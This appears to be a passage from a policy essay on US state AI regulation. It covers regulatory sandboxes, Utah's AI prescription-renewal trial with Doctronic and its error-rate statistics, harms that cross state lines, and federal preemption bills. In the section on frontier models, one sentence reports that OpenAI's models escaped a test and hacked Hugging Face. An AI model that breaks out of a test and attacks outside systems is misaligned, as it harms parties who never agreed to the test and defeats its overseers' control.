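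Youngkin might not have signed the bill even if every other state had adopted the same rule, because his objection to burdensome regulation would still have applied. His statement also does not show that investment was at risk. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, but a rule about using AI to screen job applicants gives their owners little reason to build elsewhere.

"Right to compute" laws limit the restrictions a state may later place on computing. Montana passed the first in April 2025. It requires any state restriction on the private use of computing to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to adopt a risk management policy, a provision the Cato Institute emphasises. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar rights.

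A data centre's owner might value such a promise, since a state could otherwise tighten its rules after the building was finished. These laws may therefore spread through competition, like the laws Woods studied. But another likely source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators and promotes its own right-to-compute bill.

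ALEC has also promoted sandboxes. The Cato Institute reports that several states' AI laws appear to follow ALEC's model act, finalised in August 2024, which would let companies apply for "regulatory mitigation agreements". Utah had used that term in a law it enacted five months earlier. ALEC probably took the wording from Utah and made it available to legislators everywhere, whether or not their states competed for the same firms. ALEC could not have based its model on the results of Utah's trials, because the program had only just begun. The spread of sandbox bills therefore looks more like imitation and shared lobbying than a race or the learning expected under the laboratory argument.

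### Strict on models, lenient on trials

States that have passed laws on frontier models are converging on similar rules. Colorado has moved closer on high-risk decisions to the states that never adopted its approach. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) offers an explanation for both shifts: companies want rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York's amendments fit this explanation well. Illinois's audits fit it less well, although the state softened them by agreeing to accept an equivalent federal standard.

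Sandboxes can exist alongside strict frontier laws because sandboxes relax other rules. If HB 286 had passed, Utah would have required the developer of a large model to publish a safety plan, but a small health company using that model could still have received a waiver from medical licensing rules. Cox's letter is consistent with Utah's sandbox for the same reason.

States are strict about some AI applications as well as about models. ABC News reports that a growing number of states restrict how chatbots may interact with people, especially children, and that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Leniency toward applications is mostly confined to named trials in Utah and to whatever Texas approves.

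A race to loosen rules would be hardest to detect in those trials. In May 2026, Utah's maximum test length rose to 36 months, the same limit Texas had introduced four months earlier. Utah may have been matching Texas, or its officials may have found that medical companies needed more time. The same amendments also tightened some consumer protections, which Utah would have had little reason to do if it were trying to offer laxer rules than Texas. Delaware's later draft set a shorter limit than either state's.

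## When a local trial produces useful knowledge

The laboratory argument takes its name from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court. Oklahoma required a licence to sell ice, and the New State Ice Company used the law against a businessman named Liebmann, who had begun selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. The Court struck the law down, but Brandeis thought Oklahoma should have been free to try it. In his best-known sentence, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, he wrote that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

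Brandeis was defending a state's right to try something. That sentence does not promise that the state will measure the results, or that anyone will learn from them. The claim that sandboxes improve policy needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. States try different policies.
2. They measure the results.
3. They publish what they find.
4. Other governments learn from it.
5. Failures stay small.

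Karnataka does not meet the first premise because it has run no trials. For states that do run trials, the second and fifth premises are in tension. A trial with few patients limits the harm a bad product can do, but it may be too small to reveal rare errors.

### Why states may wait for others to go first

Suppose a trial of medical software would require 10 units of money, staff time and political risk from its host state, and the result would be worth 8 units to each of the fifty states. Together the states would gain 400 units, but no state would run the trial alone, because it would give up more than it gained.

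Susan Rose-Ackerman (1980), a legal scholar and economist, argued that politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to let other states experiment first. A governor takes the blame if an experiment fails, but can wait and copy whatever worked elsewhere. States may therefore run too few risky experiments, even though all of them would like to see the results.

Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy (2009) revisited the argument and found reasons why the shortage might be smaller for some policies than for others. Copying takes work, because the second state must find out whether the policy worked and adapt it to its own laws. The first state may also get something that latecomers cannot, as Utah did when it attracted the company Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying the firm picked Utah partly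 because it had the "most mature AI sandbox".

The desire to attract AI developers, which worries critics of sandboxes, may persuade a state to run a trial before others do. But it also gives the state a reason to present the results favourably, since a published failure would discourage other developers from coming.

Steven Callander and Bård Harstad (2015) identified another problem, in how states choose which policies to test. In their model, districts with different preferences would learn most from one another if they tested similar policies. But when left to themselves, each picks a policy that its neighbour would not want to copy, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment instead of waiting. The resulting experiments are too different to be of much use to other districts. Delaware's planned test of companies run by AI agents would also be of little use to other states, but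 for a different reason. Few other states earn a third of their revenue from registering companies, so few could apply what Delaware learned about its new legal form.

### Chinese pilots in prosperous places

The largest study of whether governments learn from local trials covers China, where the central government often tries a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected data on 633 of these trials from 1980 to 2020. More than 80% took place in areas that were richer than the rest of the country.

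Local officials who hoped for promotion also put extra money and effort into making the trials succeed, and other places could not match this once the policy went national. Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully correct for either problem when it evaluated the results, so policies looked better in trials than they turned out to be.

Utah chooses the companies, drugs and patients in its trial, though not the counties. Doctronic's list of drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its users volunteer, and must be able to verify their identity online and photograph a pill bottle. People who can do that are probably better than average at managing their medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". These limits are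 sensible for safety, but a good result would provide little evidence about frail patients or riskier drugs.

### Utah's chatbot agreement and chatbot law

Utah signed its first sandbox agreement, with the mental health app ElizaChat, on 2 December 2024. A law on mental health chatbots followed within months, and the agreement is sometimes taken as proof that the sandbox leads to better law. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement gave the company time to correct lapses into unlicensed therapy and required a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. TechBuzz News reported that consumer protection law continued to apply in full.

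The legislature passed the chatbot law, H.B. 452, in early 2025. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it restricts what a mental health chatbot may do with personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

Three months is too short for a trial of a therapy app to teach lawmakers much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes a more likely source of the law. By the end of 2024, the office had surveyed licensed professionals in Utah, held panels and focus groups, and begun revising legislative language. Officials learned by asking people, which any state can do without waiving a rule. It is unclear whether ElizaChat's test produced any findings.

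In the second agreement, the state had a more precise question. It wants to know whether a hygienist using software that reads dental X-rays can make certain diagnoses without a dentist. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the project, a 12-month test with the mobile dental company Dentacor. The obvious check is to have a dentist examine the same X-rays and count the differences, but it is unclear whether the state has done this.

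### Software that renews prescriptions

Doctronic's trial has the fullest public documentation of any in Utah. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The published version of the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still titled a draft.

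The state's licensing division exempted the company from enforcement of licensing rules and relaxed parts of the telehealth rules, such as the duty to give patients their medical records. The division also will not discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct if their only part in a renewal was being the named prescriber.

A patient who wants a renewal proves who they are and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot change the dose or start a new drug. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the software must refer the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

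Human checks would decrease in three phases. Under the original agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic reports monthly on how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it hears of. The agreement also lists benchmarks for each phase, including technical success, patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Most concern whether the service runs smoothly and agrees with doctors. None directly measures the effect on patients' health, and the agreement sets no score that the software must reach to move to the next phase. Legion Health's later agreement does set required scores, with rates of agreement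 with doctors of 98% and then 99%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit by tricking the system, but the office judged that these posed little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

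Utah published five months of results from its AI prescribing pilot in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

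A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two doctors thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If only the doubtful cases got a second opinion, the second review could only raise the agreement rate, which makes the figure less impressive. Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion Health, if the two trials count agreement in the same way.

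The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer wants to reach the next phase. The office has started an independent review, which should be more reliable than the first set of figures. The 91% rate would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often two doctors agree about the same renewal when neither has seen the software's answer.

### What 250 clean cases can show

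Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The software might make no serious errors at all, or it might make them so rarely that none turned up in those 250.

If each renewal has an independent probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which values of *p* would make a clean result less likely than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 250 renewals, that is 1.2%. Software with that error rate would still get through 250 renewals without a serious error about one time in twenty, and it would make about 120 serious errors over 10,000 renewals.

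| Renewals checked with no serious error | Highest error rate not ruled out | Stage of Doctronic's trial |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | End of the first phase, as first agreed |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of the second phase, as first agreed |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | End of the first phase under the new rule, if there are nine groups of drugs |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | During the third phase, as first agreed |

The table counts one renewal per patient. Under the original terms, Doctronic would have needed another 1,750 checked renewals after the second phase to get the figure down to 0.1%. With doctors checking 5% to 10% of cases, that would take 17,500 to 35,000 renewals.

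Utah has since improved the first phase, and the office now requires doctors to check 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can move on. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, such as heart drugs and blood thinners, so if those are the groups, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions. Testing each group separately is a bigger improvement than the larger total, because the old rule could have let the software move on after 250 renewals that included hardly any blood thinners. Even if doctors found no errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 1.2%.

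The second phase could be weaker than the agreement requires. Under the agreement, doctors must review every case for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase. That would add only about 100 checked cases. On the original numbers, the two phases together could then rule out only rates above about 0.9%.

The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the 1.2% becomes 2.4%. Some errors may not be visible in the file, for example when a patient forgets to mention a new drug and nobody finds out until the patient is in hospital.

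The error rate Utah should aim for depends on how often doctors now make serious mistakes in ordinary renewals, so it may not have to prove a rate below 0.1%. If doctors make a serious mistake in 2% of renewals, 250 cases without one are already encouraging, but if they do so in one case in 10,000, even 3,000 such cases are too few. Utah cannot tell how often doctors make these mistakes from the agreement rates it has published.

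Legion Health's pass mark has the same weakness. Its software can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, or 1.6%, but by a similar calculation the true rate could still be about 3.6%. A disagreement is usually much less serious than a dangerous prescription, so that rate may be tolerable. But the trial would need many more cases to measure the rare errors that could kill someone.

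### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose doctors advise the state on licensing, learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the service had opened. In April 2026 it asked for an immediate suspension. The board wrote that each prescription renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, and that people who renew without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. It complained that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have people with medical training review the plan first.

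The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They would not suspend the trial because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals. They also said the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter should have acted through a public meeting.

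The state's reply is convincing about the first phase. A patient whose renewal a doctor approves runs little more risk than a customer of any other telehealth company. But that phase mainly shows whether the software agrees with doctors who are checking it. It can't show what happens when they stop checking, which is what the board feared.

Doctronic had promised in its proposal that the trial would give the medical board a chance to learn and shape policy, which makes the late notice to the board look worse. The office has since formed a working group with the board.

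Officials also argued that Doctronic should be compared with real medical practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that in many clinics, a doctor approves renewals from a queue with limited review of each patient. Pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills based on dispensing history. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than some of these alternatives. It would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who may make up 22% of Utah's adults.

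The same memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Doctronic's service is for long-term illness, where old test results and blood pressure readings matter most, and a pharmacist may also know the patient. As a compromise, the office recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and document why they refuse. It justified this partly by the data the trial would produce. Patients would therefore accept some of the risk for the sake of knowledge that benefits others, as they do in a clinical trial, which makes their informed consent and the quality of the study more important.

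The criticism changed the trial. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about some of the drugs on the list, the office proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It has since removed flecainide and the sedative butalbital. It also proposed stricter monitoring for blood thinners, steroids and one diuretic. Officials had found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a limit on damages that could be as low as $200. They proposed deleting the clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. This is useful knowledge about how to write such an agreement, but it came from doctors and from officials who read the terms of service, and little of it came from patient statistics.

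Liability still worries outside experts. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its guide that patients keep every right to sue, that companies must have malpractice cover for AI or insure themselves, and that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription. It adds that the licensing standards for the clinicians responsible are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the clause in Doctronic's agreement that protects named prescribers from discipline. A patient could still sue such a doctor, but the doctor would have less reason to worry about what the software did in their name.

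Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a product wins approval for one task and gradually does more with less scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Health Affairs* for common standards for deciding when medical AI is ready to practise, much as licensing does for people. Such standards would need evidence, which trials like Utah's could supply if other states trusted the measurements.

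According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law also technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A state that copied Utah would likewise depend on the agency staying out.

### First prescriptions and a draft law

In October 2026 Utah approved three new trials of AI that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The trials raised the number of companies known to have joined Utah's sandbox from four to seven, all in health care. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) also lists the hospital groups University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among those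 that signed contracts to test tools and report back.

August AI, Doctronic and Legion Health renew prescriptions. Expect Fitness may assess patients, screen their symptoms and offer gentle physical therapy exercises. Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe approved creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review by doctors.

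Starting with acne is cautious, because a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. Still, the state moved from renewals to first prescriptions within nine months, and Doctronic was still in its first phase in August. Either the office had learned enough from a few months of supervised renewals to justify the move, or it was approving new trials faster than the old ones produced results. The new trials were only two months old in early December, so their results will come later. The office plans to have outside evaluators vet the technical and clinical aspects of future proposals, which would address part of the medical board's complaint.

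Utah may soon change the underlying law. On 24 November the office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published draft legislation for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's terms. Software that acts before a clinician has meaningfully reviewed its output could operate in Utah only under a sandbox agreement. No agreement could waive malpractice liability, and whoever controls such software, including the developer, could be sued as a health care provider.

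The draft would settle much of the dispute over who pays for mistakes. But it would not count checking a sample, or checking after the patient has the prescription, as meaningful review, and Doctronic's second and third phases depend on those checks. A company that passed every phase would still need a sandbox agreement, which lasts at most three years. Unless lawmakers created another route, the company would then have to return to having a doctor review every renewal before it is issued, even if the trial had succeeded.

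As with the chatbot law, Utah has drafted its rule before finishing its trials. The office calls the text "not set in stone", so later results could still change it.

### Privileges for chosen firms

Knight and Mitchell worry about competitors left outside a sandbox, and they see its waivers as a kind of privilege. The chosen company can sell something its rivals cannot, so it gets customers and experience first. If officials decide who gets in, companies also have reason to spend money on winning those officials over.

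The Oklahoma law that Brandeis defended as an experiment in the ice case had a similar effect. The majority objected to its licences because they shut out new businesses and gave existing ones a monopoly, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. A sandbox usually favours a newcomer, which is better for competition at first, but the newcomer can become the protected company if the rule it was exempted from still applies to everyone else.

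Utah tries to limit the appearance of favouritism. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, and officials told the medical board that the state does not promote any private company. But the Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial in a release whose title sounds promotional, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

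One remedy is open entry, where any company that meets the same conditions can get the same waiver. Utah has moved toward this in practice, since three companies now have agreements to renew prescriptions. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* still states that "no company has a right to be in the sandbox". A small office needs some discretion because it could not properly supervise fifty companies, and fewer are enough to answer a trial's question.

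Utah does well on a second remedy, which is to publish the terms. It posts the signed agreements, including the full list of drugs each company may prescribe. A rival can see what Doctronic received and ask for the same, and a critic can spot a clause like the one protecting named prescribers.

The third remedy is to extend a successful waiver to everyone. This matters most because the state then uses the trial to judge the rule itself, rather than only to favour one company. If software can renew prescriptions safely, the state should let any equally safe software do so, and if it cannot, the first company should lose its waiver too. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also sees a risk of preferential treatment, proposes replacing waivers for named companies with waivers for any product that meets a performance benchmark. Officials would need to write the benchmark carefully, because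 one based on the first company's product could shut out a better product that works differently.

### Telling a trial from a concession

A state that wants to learn from a trial has to decide in advance what it wants to know and what result would change its mind. It can skip both steps if it mainly wants to please a company. The checklist below applies six questions to Doctronic's trial and to Arizona's 2015 order on driverless cars, which did not require companies to report results.

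| | What to ask | Doctronic in Utah | Driverless cars in Arizona, 2015 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which rule might be wrong, and what would show it? | Whether software can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval | None stated for companies to answer |
| Comparison | What would have happened under the ordinary rule? | Doctors' reviews of the software's decisions, but no published error rate for ordinary renewals | None |
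| Measure | Which outcomes will the state count, and who counts them? | Agreement rates, complaints and known harm, at first from the company's own doctors | No routine safety data |
| Stopping rule | What result would end or pause the trial? | The office can end it at any time, but the agreement names no error rate | None until the governor suspended Uber |
| Publication | Will other states see bad results as well as good ones? | Agreement and early results published | No reports to publish |
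| Expiry | When does the waiver end unless someone renews it? | 12 months, with possible extensions | No end date |

Doctronic's trial is closer to an experiment than Arizona's order was. Its largest gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary renewals, which would be cheap to add. The office could mix renewals from Utah clinics with the software's and have independent doctors judge them without knowing which were which. It could also write down how many serious errors would stop the trial before the doctors start their review.

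## Harm across state lines and the role of national governments

Brandeis wanted states to experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Utah's prescription trial comes close to that, because the patients it could hurt live in Utah. Other AI products can hurt people in states that never agreed to a test. The fourth premise of the race argument is that some harm falls outside the host state, which gives that state less reason to refuse a dangerous test.

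### A clinic tool, a chatbot and a frontier model

Suppose three clinics in Salt Lake City test software that selects patients for biopsy from photographs of their moles. Every patient lives in Utah and has signed a consent form. If the software misses a cancer, the patient's family can complain to a Utah legislator.

Taxpayers in other states would still bear some of the cost. The federal government runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, and pays at least half the cost of Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Suppose the software misses two cancers among 1,000 patients, and treating each one late costs an extra $200,000. If federal programmes paid half, taxpayers across the country would share a bill of $200,000. But the patients would still be in Utah, and a governor probably fears a preventable death more than a hospital bill. If the company has insurance,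 Medicare and Medicaid can also recover much of their spending from the patients' compensation.

A chatbot is hard to confine to one state. Suppose Utah lets a company offer AI therapy without a licensed therapist, and a woman in Idaho uses the service. States generally treat health care as taking place where the patient is, so Utah's waiver doesn't give the company the right to treat her, but Idaho's regulators may never find out that it did.

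The company can use internet addresses to check roughly where its users are, but anyone can disguise theirs with cheap software. Asking for a driving licence works better, though it may put off people who want help in private. If a check wrongly admits 3% of a chatbot's 20,000 users, 600 of them are outsiders. A cap of 1,000 users would reduce that to 30.

If the chatbot harms the woman in Idaho, she may have trouble suing at home. An American court can usually hear such a case against an out-of-state company only if the company directed its business at the court's state, and this company could point out that it tried to keep Idahoans away. Utah could solve this by making the company agree, as a condition of its waiver, that injured users may sue where they live.

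A frontier model can do harm anywhere. Suppose a state attracts a developer by promising never to regulate its models, and someone later uses one to attack hospital computers. If the victims were spread across the country in proportion to population, a state with Utah's population would suffer about 1% of the harm. In a milder case, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

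The usual safeguards do little to prevent or compensate for harm across state lines. A cap on users does not protect people who never use the model, because one malicious user may be enough to harm them. Liability works only if the developer can pay and the victims can show that the model made a difference. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a federal bill that covers incidents with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Few start-ups could pay for harm on that scale, and an ordinary insurance policy would not cover it. American nuclear power companies must buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, which provides about $16 billion, but AI developers have no similar arrangement.

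| | Clinic tool | Therapy chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders at risk | Taxpayers who fund federal health programmes | Users who get past the location check | Potentially anyone |
| User cap | Limits total harm | Limits harm in every state | Little use |
| Insurance | Can cover most likely claims | Must extend to users in other states | Probably too small for a catastrophe |
| Liability | Local courts can hear the case | Stronger if users can sue at home | Weak if losses exceed the developer's assets |
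| Location limit | Easy, because patients visit the clinic | Leaky | Useless once someone steals or copies the model |

The known participants in Utah's sandbox resemble the first two cases, and they either verify patients' identities or see them in person. The fourth premise is therefore weak for the waivers states have granted so far. It is strong for frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have added duties for those models instead of removing them.

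Spillovers can leave rules too weak even when no company threatens to move. California pays to enforce its frontier AI law and deals with developers' complaints, while people in Ohio get much of the protection for free. A state that can rely on California has less reason to write its own law.

### When states honour each other's waivers

Reciprocity clauses, under which one state honours another's sandbox approval, saved fintech firms little because they still had to apply to each state.

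States could learn more by pooling their test results. Suppose Utah, Idaho, Nevada and Arizona each let the same software renew 250 prescriptions, and doctors find no serious errors in any of them. Each state alone could rule out a serious error rate above 1.2%, but their 1,000 combined cases could rule out a rate above about 0.3%, provided that the states counted errors in the same way. The combined results would also cover a wider range of patients.

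The serious drawback of automatic recognition is that firms would apply wherever the terms were easiest. The Texas sandbox law does not require firms to tell customers that the customers are in a trial. If Utah honoured every Texas approval, a company that disliked Utah's conditions could apply in Texas and then treat patients in Utah. States might then compete to be the easiest place to enter, as the OECD feared when it warned about forum shopping.

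The American nursing compact suggests a way to avoid this problem. About forty states belong to it, and a nurse licensed in one can work in the others. The members agreed on common licensing requirements. A nurse must also obey the law of the state where the patient is, and that state can stop her from practising there. AI sandboxes could copy this arrangement. The first state would examine the product against a shared standard, and each other state would set its own cap on users and keep the power to end the test there. The states would also have to tell one another promptly about injuries.

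### What a national government can do

A national floor sets minimum conditions that no state may relax. Congress could require any company that tests AI on patients to obtain their consent, carry insurance and report serious injuries within 15 days. Federal rules for new drug trials already work much like this. They require informed consent and ethics review in every state, and states can add further protections.

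Only a national minimum standard, or floor, stops states from weakening their testing rules to compete for developers. In the two-state game, a floor at the strict level would give both states the result they would have agreed on. Congress would have to impose the duties on companies, because the Constitution does not let it order Utah to keep or enforce its own rules. Congress would also have to set the floor at the right level, since requiring a doctor's approval for every prescription renewal would end Doctronic's trial everywhere, including in rural areas where patients might gain most.

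A ceiling bars states from being stricter than a national limit. It addresses the problem of a large state in effect setting the rules for companies and customers elsewhere, but it doesn't stop states from underbidding each other with lighter rules to attract developers. If Congress forbade states to require anything more than a quarterly report from sandbox firms, Utah would have to drop its requirement that doctors check prescriptions, but Texas could still abolish its quarterly report.

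| National response | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | States undercut each other, or export harm | A badly chosen minimum blocks useful trials everywhere |
| Ceiling | Companies face many strict laws, or one large state's law everywhere | States can still lower their rules |
| National sandbox | State waivers cannot lift federal rules | States can still offer laxer terms of their own, and mistakes can reach the whole country |
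| Central licensing of local trials | Trials put outsiders at risk or measure different things | Approval may be slow or depend on political favour |

Congress can set a single standard that states may neither relax nor exceed. This prevents states from competing for developers through lighter rules on that subject, but it also prevents them from trying different rules to see which work best.

Central licensing would let states keep experimenting. A state would propose a trial and a national body would decide whether to approve it, perhaps on condition that the state carried insurance for people outside its borders and used the same measures as other states. This would address Callander and Harstad's worry that states choose experiments too different to teach each other much. But a hostile administration could refuse trials in states run by the other party.

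### What Washington has tried

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state laws that regulate AI. Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism* how the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The moratorium would have limited how strictly states could regulate AI but set no minimum standard. The House text made an exception for state laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to simplify licensing. Utah could therefore have kept waiving its rules and offering easier terms each year, while Colorado could not have enforced its law on algorithmic discrimination. A legislature worried about a race to the bottom would have set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones.

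Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act that September. It would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. It would not override state law, so a company with a federal waiver might still need one from Utah. The act would fill a gap for medical AI, because no state can waive the federal rules on medicines.

There is also a proposal to adopt Utah's model nationally. The most useful part to copy would be the individual contract, in which officials set conditions such as Legion Health's 98% pass mark. Scale would be the hardest part, because Utah's office has seven known participants and could visit all of them in a week, whereas a federal office might receive hundreds of applications. It would need either a large staff or standard terms, and standard terms would lose much of the value of individual contracts.

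Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

President Trump acted alone on 11 December by issuing an executive order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state's law, so the order relies on indirect tools. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the main ones: a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a review to identify objectionable laws, and limits on broadband funding for states that keep them. The order also calls for a national law to replace the state ones, with exceptions including child safety and the states'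 own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*.

The task force is likely to argue that state AI laws interfere with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states.

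The administration has also supported companies that sue. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July federal proposal that singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it.

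In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). The framework also recommended national sandboxes. It created no legal obligations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so states remained free to ignore it.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June the administration was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety, fake likenesses and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Bullock had predicted such a bargain, arguing that a moratorium alone could not win enough Democratic votes.

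Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of their own that month. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft's requirements for frontier developers, which included safety reports and whistleblower protections. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data.

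Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for yearly audits. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

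The bill would barely affect sandboxes because it preserves state rules on how people and businesses use AI, which are the rules Utah waives for medical companies. If it passed, Utah and Texas could still compete to offer looser rules for medical chatbots.

The Senate was working on a third version in September. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not published any text or agreed on who should test the models. Later that month, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to act immediately to regulate AI development comprehensively (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress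 to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so some of the July details may change.

### The dispute over preemption

The White House supports preemption on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies, disrupts interstate commerce and slows innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary* (2026). A start-up with twelve employees cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. If it follows the strictest set everywhere, one state's legislators have in effect decided for the other forty-nine.

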